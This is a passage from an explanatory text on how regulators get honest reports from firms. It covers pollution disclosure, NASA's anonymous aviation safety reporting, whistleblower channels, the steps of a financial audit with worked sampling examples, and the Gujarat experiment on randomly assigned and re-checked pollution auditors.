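That fall does not prove that publicity worked, because Congress tightened the air pollution laws in 1990 and nobody had comparable national figures from before the inventory. Stock prices provide better evidence. James Hamilton found that when the government first released the data in June 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the forty companies with the largest abnormal falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Investors had apparently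 learned something new, and managers responded. Heavy polluters may also have had more cheap cuts available, which would explain part of the difference.

Konar and Cohen had to rely on emissions that the companies reported. The law lets plants estimate their releases without installing monitors, so a plant can report a fall just by changing how it calculates them. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always confirm large reported falls. Reports for lead and nitric acid also looked suspect when they checked how often the numbers began with each digit, since invented or carelessly estimated figures tend to depart from the usual pattern.

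Plants can also drop out of the data by falling below the reporting threshold. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 appears to have eliminated its releases. Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts during the 1990s. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but by less than the reported decline.

### Confessing to NASA

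Publicity gives a polluter a reason to change, but it could easily discourage a pilot from admitting a mistake that nobody else saw. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

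The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect safety reports, but it also punishes pilots. It recognised that this would discourage people from trusting the scheme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. So it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened in April 1976.

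A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report form with a strip carrying her name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. An analyst then removes anything else that could identify her. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them to punish anyone. The promise doesn't cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with names attached.

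The FAA may still learn of the violation from radar or a controller. It can then make a formal finding against her, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she proves that she sent the report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. These limits keep the scheme from protecting reckless pilots. They also make the report a form of insurance, which is useful to her only because the FAA might discover the violation anyway.

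NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. It says reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA is assessing its own system, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. It does not verify the reports, and people choose which events to send in, so the totals do not show how common a problem is.

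Someone must also act on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that safety data had shown repeated close encounters there between helicopters and airplanes, but the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time. Several reporting systems had captured thousands of these encounters. An investigator quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* said the FAA largely reviewed them one at a time to see whether somebody had broken a rule, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

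### When silence pays

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence. If *p* is the chance of discovery, *F* the penalty for concealment and *C* the cost of reporting, it stays silent when *p × F* is less than *C*.

Suppose a chemical company discovers a leak that it must report. Reporting would cost it $200,000, concealment carries a $1 million penalty, and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out. Concealment then has an expected cost of $50,000, which is less than the cost of reporting. To make reporting cheaper than concealment, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 20% ($200,000 divided by $1 million) or the penalty above $4 million ($200,000 divided by 5%).

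| Change to the example | Chance of discovery | Penalty | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $1 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Immunity | 5% | $1 million | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| More inspections | 25% | $1 million | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Possible whistleblowers | about 22% | $1 million | $200,000 | about $224,000 |
| Higher penalty | 5% | $5 million | $200,000 | $250,000 |

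Immunity lowers the cost of reporting. In the table, the assumed fine for the leak is $160,000 of the original $200,000, and the regulator waives it for companies that report the leak themselves. The company still pays its lawyers and may still face lawsuits, but reporting is now slightly cheaper than staying silent. Companies may take less care to prevent leaks if they can always avoid the fine by reporting them, which is why the FAA does not grant immunity for deliberate violations.

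Inspections raise the chance of discovery, but raising it from 5% to 25% may take several times as many inspectors. Whistleblowers can raise it at lower cost. If ten employees know about a leak and each has an independent 2% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. Combined with the 5% chance from inspections, that makes about 22%. A secret that requires many people's cooperation is therefore riskier to keep, unless fear of the same boss keeps them all silent.

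The calculation leaves out several things, including the people who drink the water. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, when a manager may lose this year's bonus by reporting and expect to have left before anyone discovers the leak. A small company with only $1 million cannot pay a $4 million penalty, so raising the penalty further will not deter it. Some companies do not know they have a duty to report. Brehm and Hamilton studied Minnesota plants that failed to file with the Toxics Release Inventory, and concluded that ignorance probably explained more of the violations than evasion did. Higher penalties have little effect on managers who have never heard of the form, but a letter telling them about it might help.

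Companies can also file a false report, which looks like compliance and may cost them less than filing an honest report or none at all. Somebody has to check the contents of reports to deter this.

### Reports the organisation does not control

A company's lawyers can edit its official reports before anyone outside sees them. Whistleblower channels let employees tell the regulator what they know without that editing, and tips expose more workplace frauds than audits do.

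Many reporting channels start inside the organisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of listed companies, made up of independent directors, to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. A 2019 European Union directive requires most companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. A manager who hears of a problem early can fix it quickly, but she can also suppress the complaint or try to find out who made it.

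External channels reduce that danger and can pay for information. Since 2010, the SEC has had to give eligible whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Its rules also bar employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it. But in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the 2010 act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her boss first must rely on older and generally weaker protections, which gives her a reason to go straight to the regulator.

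Whistleblowers can be mistaken or pursue a grudge, so a tip is a reason to investigate, not proof of wrongdoing. A long list of complaints need not mean that an organisation is badly run. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined the internal hotlines of American public companies and found that those with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The reports may not have prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may simply have hotlines that employees trust. Still, a regulator with few inspectors might do well to visit sites that never report anything.

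## Carrying out a financial audit

The auditor of a company's accounts must decide whether figures that someone else prepared are accurate enough for outsiders to rely on. She works in a fairly fixed order, because how much she checks at each step depends on what she found in the previous one. Auditors in most countries follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of American listed companies follow much the same steps under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

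Suppose a British company that makes restaurant ovens has annual sales of £400 million and a profit before tax of £40 million. At the end of the year, its customers owe it £60 million, which accountants call its receivables.

### Before the testing starts

The audit firm first decides whether to accept the client. It checks that it has no financial interest in the oven maker, that its staff understand manufacturing, and that the directors seem honest, since the auditor will rely on much of what they say. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published for audits of federal agencies, also has auditors settle the terms with management at this stage. The directors accept in writing that they are responsible for the accounts and must give the auditor access to records and staff. If they want to keep her out of one warehouse, it is much easier for the firm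 to refuse the job now than to resign halfway through.

Next she learns how the business makes money and where its figures could go wrong. If dealers may return unsold ovens and sales managers earn a bonus for reaching a yearly sales target, she will want to examine December's sales closely. She also compares the accounts with what she would expect. In one of GAO's examples, a payroll should be about 5% higher than last year's if everyone got a 5% raise and the staff hardly changed. If the oven maker's sales grew by 4% and its receivables by 20%, some customers may be paying late or may not exist. Such comparisons take little effort, but GAO warns that an auditor can rarely rely on them alone when the risk of error is high.

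She also sets materiality, the size of error that would change a reader's decision. The standards don't fix a percentage, but many auditors start from about 5% of profit before tax, which is £2 million here. She then sets a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable error, because several errors below £2 million could add up to more than that. For receivables she chooses £1.5 million. Some errors matter at any size, such as a secret payment of £50,000 to a director.

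### The audit risk model

To decide how much evidence she needs, the auditor can use a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. It combines three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests would then miss it. The auditor can't change how error-prone the business is or how good its controls were last year, so she adjusts her own tests.

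Suppose she will accept an audit risk of 5%. She assumes the worst about inherent risk and expects the company's controls to catch half of all material errors:

5% = 100% × 50% × 10%

Her tests may therefore have a 10% chance of missing a material error. If the controls turn out to be useless, control risk rises to 100% and she can allow only a 5% chance, so she has to test more. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, further divides detection risk between comparisons like the payroll one and detailed tests of individual items. If control risk is 50% and a comparison would catch a material error 70% of the time, the auditor can accept a risk of about 33% in her detailed tests (5% ÷ 50% ÷ 30%).

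European Union law applies the same reasoning to audits of regional spending. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets auditors a target of at least 60% confidence when a programme's control system is highly reliable, and at least 90% when its reliability is low.

These percentages are less scientific than they look. Nobody measures a control risk of 50%, and the PCAOB offers the formula as a planning aid that leaves some factors out. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, which is reasonable for a clerk's typing errors but less so for fraud. A finance director who overrides the controls will probably try to deceive the auditor as well, so the controls and the audit tend to fail together.

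### Testing the controls

At the oven maker, a supervisor is supposed to match every invoice to a delivery note signed by the customer before a clerk enters it in the ledger. The auditor hopes to rely on this control, so she tests it by picking 60 invoices at random from across the year and checking each one for the delivery note and the supervisor's initials.

The PCAOB gives 60 as an example of a sample size that can support the conclusion that the failure rate is below 5%, if the auditor finds no failures. If the supervisor had skipped one invoice in twenty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. With two or more failures, the auditor may have to conclude that the true rate could well exceed 5%. Because a company could otherwise improve its results by losing records, she should ordinarily count a missing file as a failure too.

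Suppose the auditor finds two invoices without initials and one with no file at all. The invoices may still be correct, since customers may have received the ovens even though nobody checked them off. But she can no longer assume that the control would catch half of all material errors, so she raises her assessment of control risk to 100% and cuts the detection risk she can accept from 10% to 5%.

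Auditors sometimes test too small a sample because they have relied on controls without testing them adequately. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one audit in which the firm made this mistake when testing revenue.

### Sampling 60 million pounds

The auditor now tests the balances themselves. She counts ovens in the warehouse to check the stock, and she needs a sample of what customers owe to check the receivables. If she drew customers at random, one who owed £200 would be as likely to be chosen as one who owed £400,000.

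Monetary-unit sampling avoids this by treating the balance as 60 million separate pounds. The auditor lists the customers with a running total of their debts, picks a random starting point and then selects pounds at regular intervals. She checks the whole balance of each customer who owes a selected pound. A customer who owes £250,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one who owes £25,000.

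The auditor finds the sample size by multiplying the receivables by a factor of 3.0 and dividing by the tolerable error. In millions of pounds, 60 × 3.0 / 1.5 = 120, so she selects 120 items, one for every £500,000 of receivables.

The factor of 3.0 comes from the probability that a sample contains no errors. If £1.5 million of the £60 million were false, one pound in 40 would be false, and a sample of 120 would contain three false pounds on average. When errors are rare and scattered, the chance of finding none when three are expected is e<sup>-3</sup>, or about 0.05. If all 120 items are correct, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error is below £1.5 million. The 60 invoices work in almost the same way, since 5% of 60 is also three. If the supervisor's control had worked, the auditor could have accepted a 10% risk, which has a factor of 2.3, and 92 items would have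 been enough.

Any customer who owes £500,000 or more is certain to be in the sample, and the EU's rules require auditors to check every item above the interval. Small items get much less attention. *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for the audit software platform HighBond, warns that the method may miss a problem in small transactions.

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field, traces the method to Kenneth Stringer, who began looking into sampling for his accounting firm in the late 1950s and worked with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan. Most items in a set of accounts are correct, so a sample may contain no errors. The usual formula then estimates the error as zero with a margin of zero, as if the auditor had checked everything. Stringer wanted a method that gave a sensible upper limit on the error even after a clean sample.

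The survey also reports that the median share of items with an error was 2.4% in 55 sets of receivables and 15.4% in 26 sets of stock records. Researchers had chosen these accounts because they contained many errors, so ordinary accounts probably contain fewer. Most errors in receivables were overstatements, which suits Stringer's method because it assumes that errors are overstatements and that no item is wrong by more than its recorded value. Errors in what a company owes its suppliers tend to be understatements, so the method is a poor choice for them.

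### Asking the customers

The oven maker's own records can't prove that its customers owe the money, so the auditor writes to each customer in the sample, states the balance and asks whether it is right. She should send the letters and receive the replies herself, because an employee who invented a customer could also forge its reply. She should also check the addresses, since companies have fooled auditors with forged confirmations.

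Many customers don't reply to confirmation requests. The auditor can then look for a payment after the year end, which is good evidence that the debt existed, or for a delivery note that the customer signed. The PCAOB points out that asking about recorded debts will not reveal unrecorded ones. To look for missing sales, the auditor has to start from the shipping documents and check that each delivery led to an invoice.

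### What one error does to the result

One customer replies that it owes £15,000, but the ledger shows £25,000, so the company has overstated this item by £10,000, or 40% of its recorded value. That error is small compared with £60 million, but the item represents £500,000 of receivables. Assuming the rest of that £500,000 is wrong in the same proportion, the projected error is 40% of £500,000, or £200,000.

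The auditor also has to allow for bad luck in the draw. Her upper limit with no errors was £1.5 million. After one error the 95% factor rises from 3.0 to 4.75, because finding an error also makes her less sure about the items she hasn't seen. She multiplies the difference of 1.75 by the size of the error:

£1.5 million + 1.75 × 0.4 × £500,000 = £1.85 million

| Items tested | Error found | Projected error | Upper limit | Within £1.5 million? |
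|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | None | None | £1.5 million | Yes |
| 120 | One item 40% too high | £200,000 | £1.85 million | No |
| 120 | One item wholly false | £500,000 | About £2.38 million | No |
| 148 | One item 40% too high | About £162,000 | £1.5 million | Just |

The upper limit exceeds the tolerable error, so the auditor can't accept the balance without more work. The auditor hasn't ruled out an error of more than £1.5 million, but this doesn't show that the balance is materially misstated, because the best estimate of the error is only £200,000. Software instructions sometimes overstate this result. For example, HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* says that the amounts are materially misstated when the limit is above materiality.

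She could test 28 more items, and if all were correct the limit would fall to £1.5 million. But an auditor who keeps adding items until the result passes is taking more than a 5% risk. Auditors who expect a few errors do better to start with a larger sample. Finding the cause of an error is often more useful than testing more items. Suppose a clerk forgot a discount that the company gives to one restaurant chain. The company can then recheck every invoice to that chain and correct the mistakes. If the auditor is satisfied that the problem affects only that chain, she can treat it separately and evaluate the remaining receivables as if the sample had no errors.

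Before she finishes, she adds up the errors in all the accounts and asks the directors to correct them. If they refuse, she compares the remaining total with the £2 million threshold for the accounts as a whole, leaving room for errors her samples may have missed.

### Why concealed fraud is harder to find

A random sample works well on scattered mistakes because the clerk who made them did not try to hide them. An auditor who draws a wrong item and asks the customer about it will probably see that it is wrong. Sampling is less reliable against fraud, because the person responsible has tried to hide the false entries and the auditor may draw one without noticing.

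Suppose fictitious sales make up £1.5 million of the receivables. The sample should still contain about three of them. But the sales manager has forged the delivery notes and persuaded friends to confirm the debts, so the auditor recognises only one fake in five. She can expect to notice 0.6 fakes, compared with three if they were ordinary errors. The chance that she notices none is e<sup>-0.6</sup>, or about 55%, up from 5%. She would need to sample 600 items to bring that chance back to 5%. If the forgeries were perfect, even checking every invoice would not reveal them.

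Other frauds are missing from the records the auditor samples. If the directors hide a loan by leaving it out of the books, no sample of recorded loans will contain it.

Auditors also look for fraud where it is most likely. They examine unusual entries managers made around the year end, check whether estimates are all biased in the same direction, and vary their tests so staff can't predict them. These targeted checks may find what a random sample would miss, but auditors can't use the results to estimate the error in the records they didn't check.

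The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, is about to become stricter. The IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) summarises a revision that applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so a company whose year starts in January will first be audited under it for its 2027 accounts. Auditors must find out how the company's whistleblower programme works, and must not design their tests to favour evidence that supports management. The revision also makes it harder for them to rebut the normal presumption that a company's revenue carries a risk of fraud. When auditors find or suspect a fraud, however small, they must understand it well enough to judge its effect on the audit, and can then set it aside only if it is clearly inconsequential. Near the end of the audit, they must reconsider whether their assessment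 of the risk is still right.

The UK's version takes effect on the same date, according to *ISA (UK) 240* from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator. Cohn reports in *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard* that the US accounting profession's own standards board proposed an update a few days before the IAASB published its revision. The PCAOB has a separate fraud standard for listed companies.

Under the IAASB's new rules, an auditor's basic duty is still to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud, and management remains mainly responsible for preventing fraud. The rules should make it harder for auditors to ignore warning signs, but they don't allow auditors to search a director's house or compel a customer to answer a letter.

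### The four opinions

The auditor gives her conclusion in one of four forms. She gives an unqualified opinion, known as unmodified in the international standards, if she concludes that the accounts give a true and fair view or, in American wording, present the company's position fairly in all material respects. If she can't reach that conclusion, the form depends on what went wrong and how much of the accounts it affects.

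| | A material problem in one part | A problem that undermines the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified: receivables are £3 million too high and the directors won't correct them | Adverse: the accounts leave out a subsidiary with huge debts |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified: she could not count the stock in one warehouse | Disclaimer: a fire destroyed the ledgers and there are no copies |

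In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for the problem described. An adverse opinion means the auditor considers the accounts as a whole to be wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. This is bad for the company because readers then have only the directors' word that the accounts are right.

Listed companies rarely publish anything but an unqualified opinion. The SEC generally won't accept accounts with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, so directors have a strong reason to correct an error once the auditor insists on it. Much of an audit's effect therefore comes before the accounts are published, and readers don't learn what the first draft looked like. Auditors' reports on listed companies do describe the hardest matters in the audit, and the revised ISA 240 pushes auditors to include matters related to fraud.

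An unqualified opinion covers less than many readers suppose. It gives reasonable assurance, not certainty, about the accounts as a whole, so individual figures may be wrong by less than a material amount. The auditor doesn't say that the directors are honest or competent, or that the shares are worth buying. The auditor must consider whether the company can stay in business, usually over about the next year, but a company with an unqualified opinion can still fail if its customers leave. The IAASB (2025) aligned its revised fraud standard with its newer going-concern standard because fraud and financial distress often occur together.

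With an audit risk of 5%, the share of audited companies whose accounts are materially false through honest mistakes could be well below one in twenty. The auditor assumed an inherent risk of 100% as a precaution, and most companies' inherent risk is lower. The formula gives little idea of the share whose accounts are materially false through fraud.

### A second opinion, on internal control

If the oven maker had shares listed in New York, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would apply to it. Managers of listed companies must assess their company's controls over financial reporting every year. The outside auditor must also give her own opinion on those controls, but Congress exempted many smaller and newly listed companies from this requirement. GAO designs its audits of federal agencies to support a similar opinion, though the White House budget office doesn't require one.

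The auditor looks for a material weakness, a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through. At the oven maker, the supervisor's three failures might amount to a material weakness unless another control, such as monthly statements to customers, would catch a false invoice in time. A single material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls. The accounts may still be correct, because nobody made a large mistake that year or because the auditor caught it. A company can therefore receive an unqualified opinion on its accounts and an adverse opinion on its controls at the same time. Investors may learn more from the opinion on the controls, since weak controls could let through an error next year.

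The opinion on controls applies to the last day of the company's fiscal year, so the timing of tests matters. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a financial company that needed passwords stored on mobile devices to reach certain assets it held for customers. The auditors watched the company use the devices after the year ended. They did nothing to establish that the company had the devices and passwords on the last day of the year, or that the control had not changed since.

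The opinion also covers only serious flaws. In five of 61 KPMG audits, the firm told the company's audit committee in writing that it had found no significant deficiencies, which are less severe. The PCAOB objected because this kind of audit gives no assurance that the auditor has found all significant deficiencies.

Complying with Section 404 is expensive, and researchers have argued about whether it is worth the money for small companies. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the size at which the rules first applied, and found that the section led companies to report earnings more cautiously but on balance lowered the market value of small companies. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay later studied companies that were exempt from the auditor's opinion. They estimated that as a group these companies lost more by not fixing weak controls than they saved in audit fees.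 The two results are compatible, since a rule can cost the average small company more than it gains while greatly helping those with weak controls, though it is hard to identify those companies without auditing them.

### The auditor's own records

The auditor has to keep working papers, which are the evidence of her own work. An experienced auditor who had no part in the job should be able to tell from them what she did, what she found and why she reached her conclusion. For a sample, GAO asks for a record of the method, the size and how she set it, the tolerable error, the items tested and the results. It also asks for evidence that the list she sampled from was complete. The oven maker's file would show the random starting point, the 120 customers, the missing £10,000 discount and the work that persuaded her the error was isolated.

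The auditor also needs to explain her judgements. If she suspected that a delivery note was forged but accepted it after investigating, GAO tells her to record why. The record protects her if she was right and lets others see where she went wrong if she was not.

The auditor must assemble the final file soon after issuing her report. American rules then let her add to it, with a date and a reason, but not remove anything. The KPMG inspection found one audit in which the firm missed the deadline for assembling the file. In another, the firm had not kept a letter in which managers of a foreign part of the client's business vouched for what they had told the auditors.

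Shareholders normally don't see the working papers, which belong to the audit firm, but regulators' inspectors do. The PCAOB notes that its inspectors have only what the auditor retained and what the company published, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. Inspectors can judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to support its opinion, but they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong.

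## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

The oven maker's directors chose the firm that audits its accounts. Shareholders formally vote on the appointment, but they almost always approve the firm the directors recommend. The company pays the audit fee, say £600,000 a year. If the auditor insists on a correction that wipes out the directors' bonuses, the directors can invite other firms to bid for next year's audit. If she lets the error pass, most of the loss falls on lenders and investors she has never met.

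Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making, and his colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. The usual reply, that an audit firm depends on its reputation and would be foolish to risk it for one client, is more convincing for the firm than for a partner whose career depends on that client. Even at the firm level, the need to protect its reputation did not keep Arthur Andersen out of the Enron scandal.

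Credit rating agencies have the same conflict, because the companies they rate usually pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

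### Remedies that leave the choice with the company

The mildest remedy changes who chooses the auditor within the company. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed American company has had to appoint the auditor, set the fee and resolve the auditor's disagreements with managers. The committee's independent directors usually gain less than managers do from a flattering profit figure, but they work part-time and get much of their information from the finance director. Matthew Beck and Elaine Mauldin found that audit fees were cut more during the recession that began in 2007 where the finance director was powerful relative to the committee, so managers evidently still influenced the negotiation.

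The Act also barred auditors from selling their audit clients some other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. A firm with a large consulting contract has more to lose by annoying the client, and it may also have to check its own colleagues' work. Audit firms argue against a ban on the grounds that advising a company teaches them things that improve the audit. The evidence that consulting fees make auditors lenient is mixed. Mark DeFond and colleagues, for example, found that auditors who earned more from other work were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. Even with a ban, the audit fee alone gives many firms enough reason to keep a client happy.

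Compulsory rotation limits how long a firm can audit the same company. A firm that must leave anyway has less reason to protect the relationship, and it knows a competitor will soon examine the same accounts. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of compulsory rotation before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Act requires firms only to change the partner in charge every five years. European Union law makes listed companies change firms after ten years, although member states can extend this to up to 24.

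The objection to rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know the business. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later. Rotation also lets the company pick the successor, who may be just as accommodating.

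### Taking the choice away

A regulator can appoint the auditor instead, so that the company can't shop for a lenient firm or fire a strict one. But the auditor may know little about the company's industry, and auditors who are sure of work may stop trying. The regulator may also have its own reasons to prefer an audit that reports few problems, which is an argument for choosing auditors at random.

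Even when someone else appoints the auditor, the company still pays her. With a central pool, companies instead pay a levy to a third party, which pays the auditors, so no auditor's fee depends on what she finds. Someone must then set the fees, and low fees can ruin the audit. In England, a central body chooses the auditors of most councils and sets the audit fees. An official review warned in 2020 that these fees were too low. Only about 1% of local bodies had audited accounts for 2022–23 by the deadline, and low fees were one of several causes.

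Re-checking is the only one of these remedies that tests the auditor's work directly. It costs money, and the second checker has to be honest too. It is most useful when someone can soon measure the same thing again, such as the smoke from a chimney. It is less useful for judgments such as the value of a bank's doubtful loans, on which two competent people may honestly disagree.

### An experiment with 473 factories

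Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested the last three remedies together. In 1995 farmers sued the government over factory waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required yearly audits of the more polluting plants, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

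As safeguards, the court required auditors to have scientific qualifications, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and they reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for work that could cost 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant. Some auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the measurements.

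In 2009 Duflo and her colleagues, working with the board, took all 473 small and medium-sized plants that were due for audits in two regions of the state. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
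- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

The old system produced false readings. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because making up a reading just under the limit cost less than taking a measurement. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings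 as compliant.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme, because several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Some manipulation continued, since 39% of the auditors' chimney readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the readings taken by the colleges.

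The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Water pollution fell most, while air pollution showed no clear change. The number of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. When the board's own inspectors found readings above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the share was under 10%.

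The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of all readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had some reason to think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had a record of violations. They estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

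The experiment's main limit is that it tested the four parts only as a package, because there were too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when accuracy pay began, which suggests this part had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised it separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting customers even with some re-checking. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip the measurements. If the researchers are right, a government that adopts half the package may get much less than half the benefit.

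### What Gujarat did afterwards

Gujarat adopted part of the package. The board approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the experiment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that the new guidelines also required double-checks of the auditors' work. But 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, found in 2019 that officials were still scrutinising the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that money, staff or the influence of existing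 auditors held up the re-checks.

So Gujarat left out the part that makes it risky to report a false figure. A plant can no longer look for an obliging auditor, but it can still try to bribe the one it is assigned.

Other states did less. An order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) offered to exempt moderately polluting plants from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly report from an auditor the board would pick at random. But 3ie reports that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, another state that had consulted on the idea, had changed its system by 2019. India's 2025 national rules on environmental audits also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes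 that the rules forbid ties between auditors and the industries they audit but do not address conflicts arising from payment, and leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue.

Duflo and her colleagues think that all third-party audits share the conflict they found in Gujarat, but they don't claim that the same remedy would work everywhere. A financial auditor needs time to learn a company's books, so a regulator might have to assign her for several years. No one can recount last December's stock, so financial regulators re-check an audit mostly by reading the auditor's file.

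### Who audits the auditors

In the United States, the PCAOB reads those files, registers the firms that audit listed companies, and can fine them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, which the SEC (2026) set at $306 million for the year. The regulator is therefore funded through something like Gujarat's central pool, but the audit firms it inspects are not.

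The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have roughly 100 or more listed clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. It publishes a report on each firm. Part I.A lists the audits in which inspectors believe the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on the company's internal controls, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, so the share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A does not measure how often a firm's audits are inadequate overall.

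The rates have fallen steeply, as Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audit about 80% of the American stock market by value.

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
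| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
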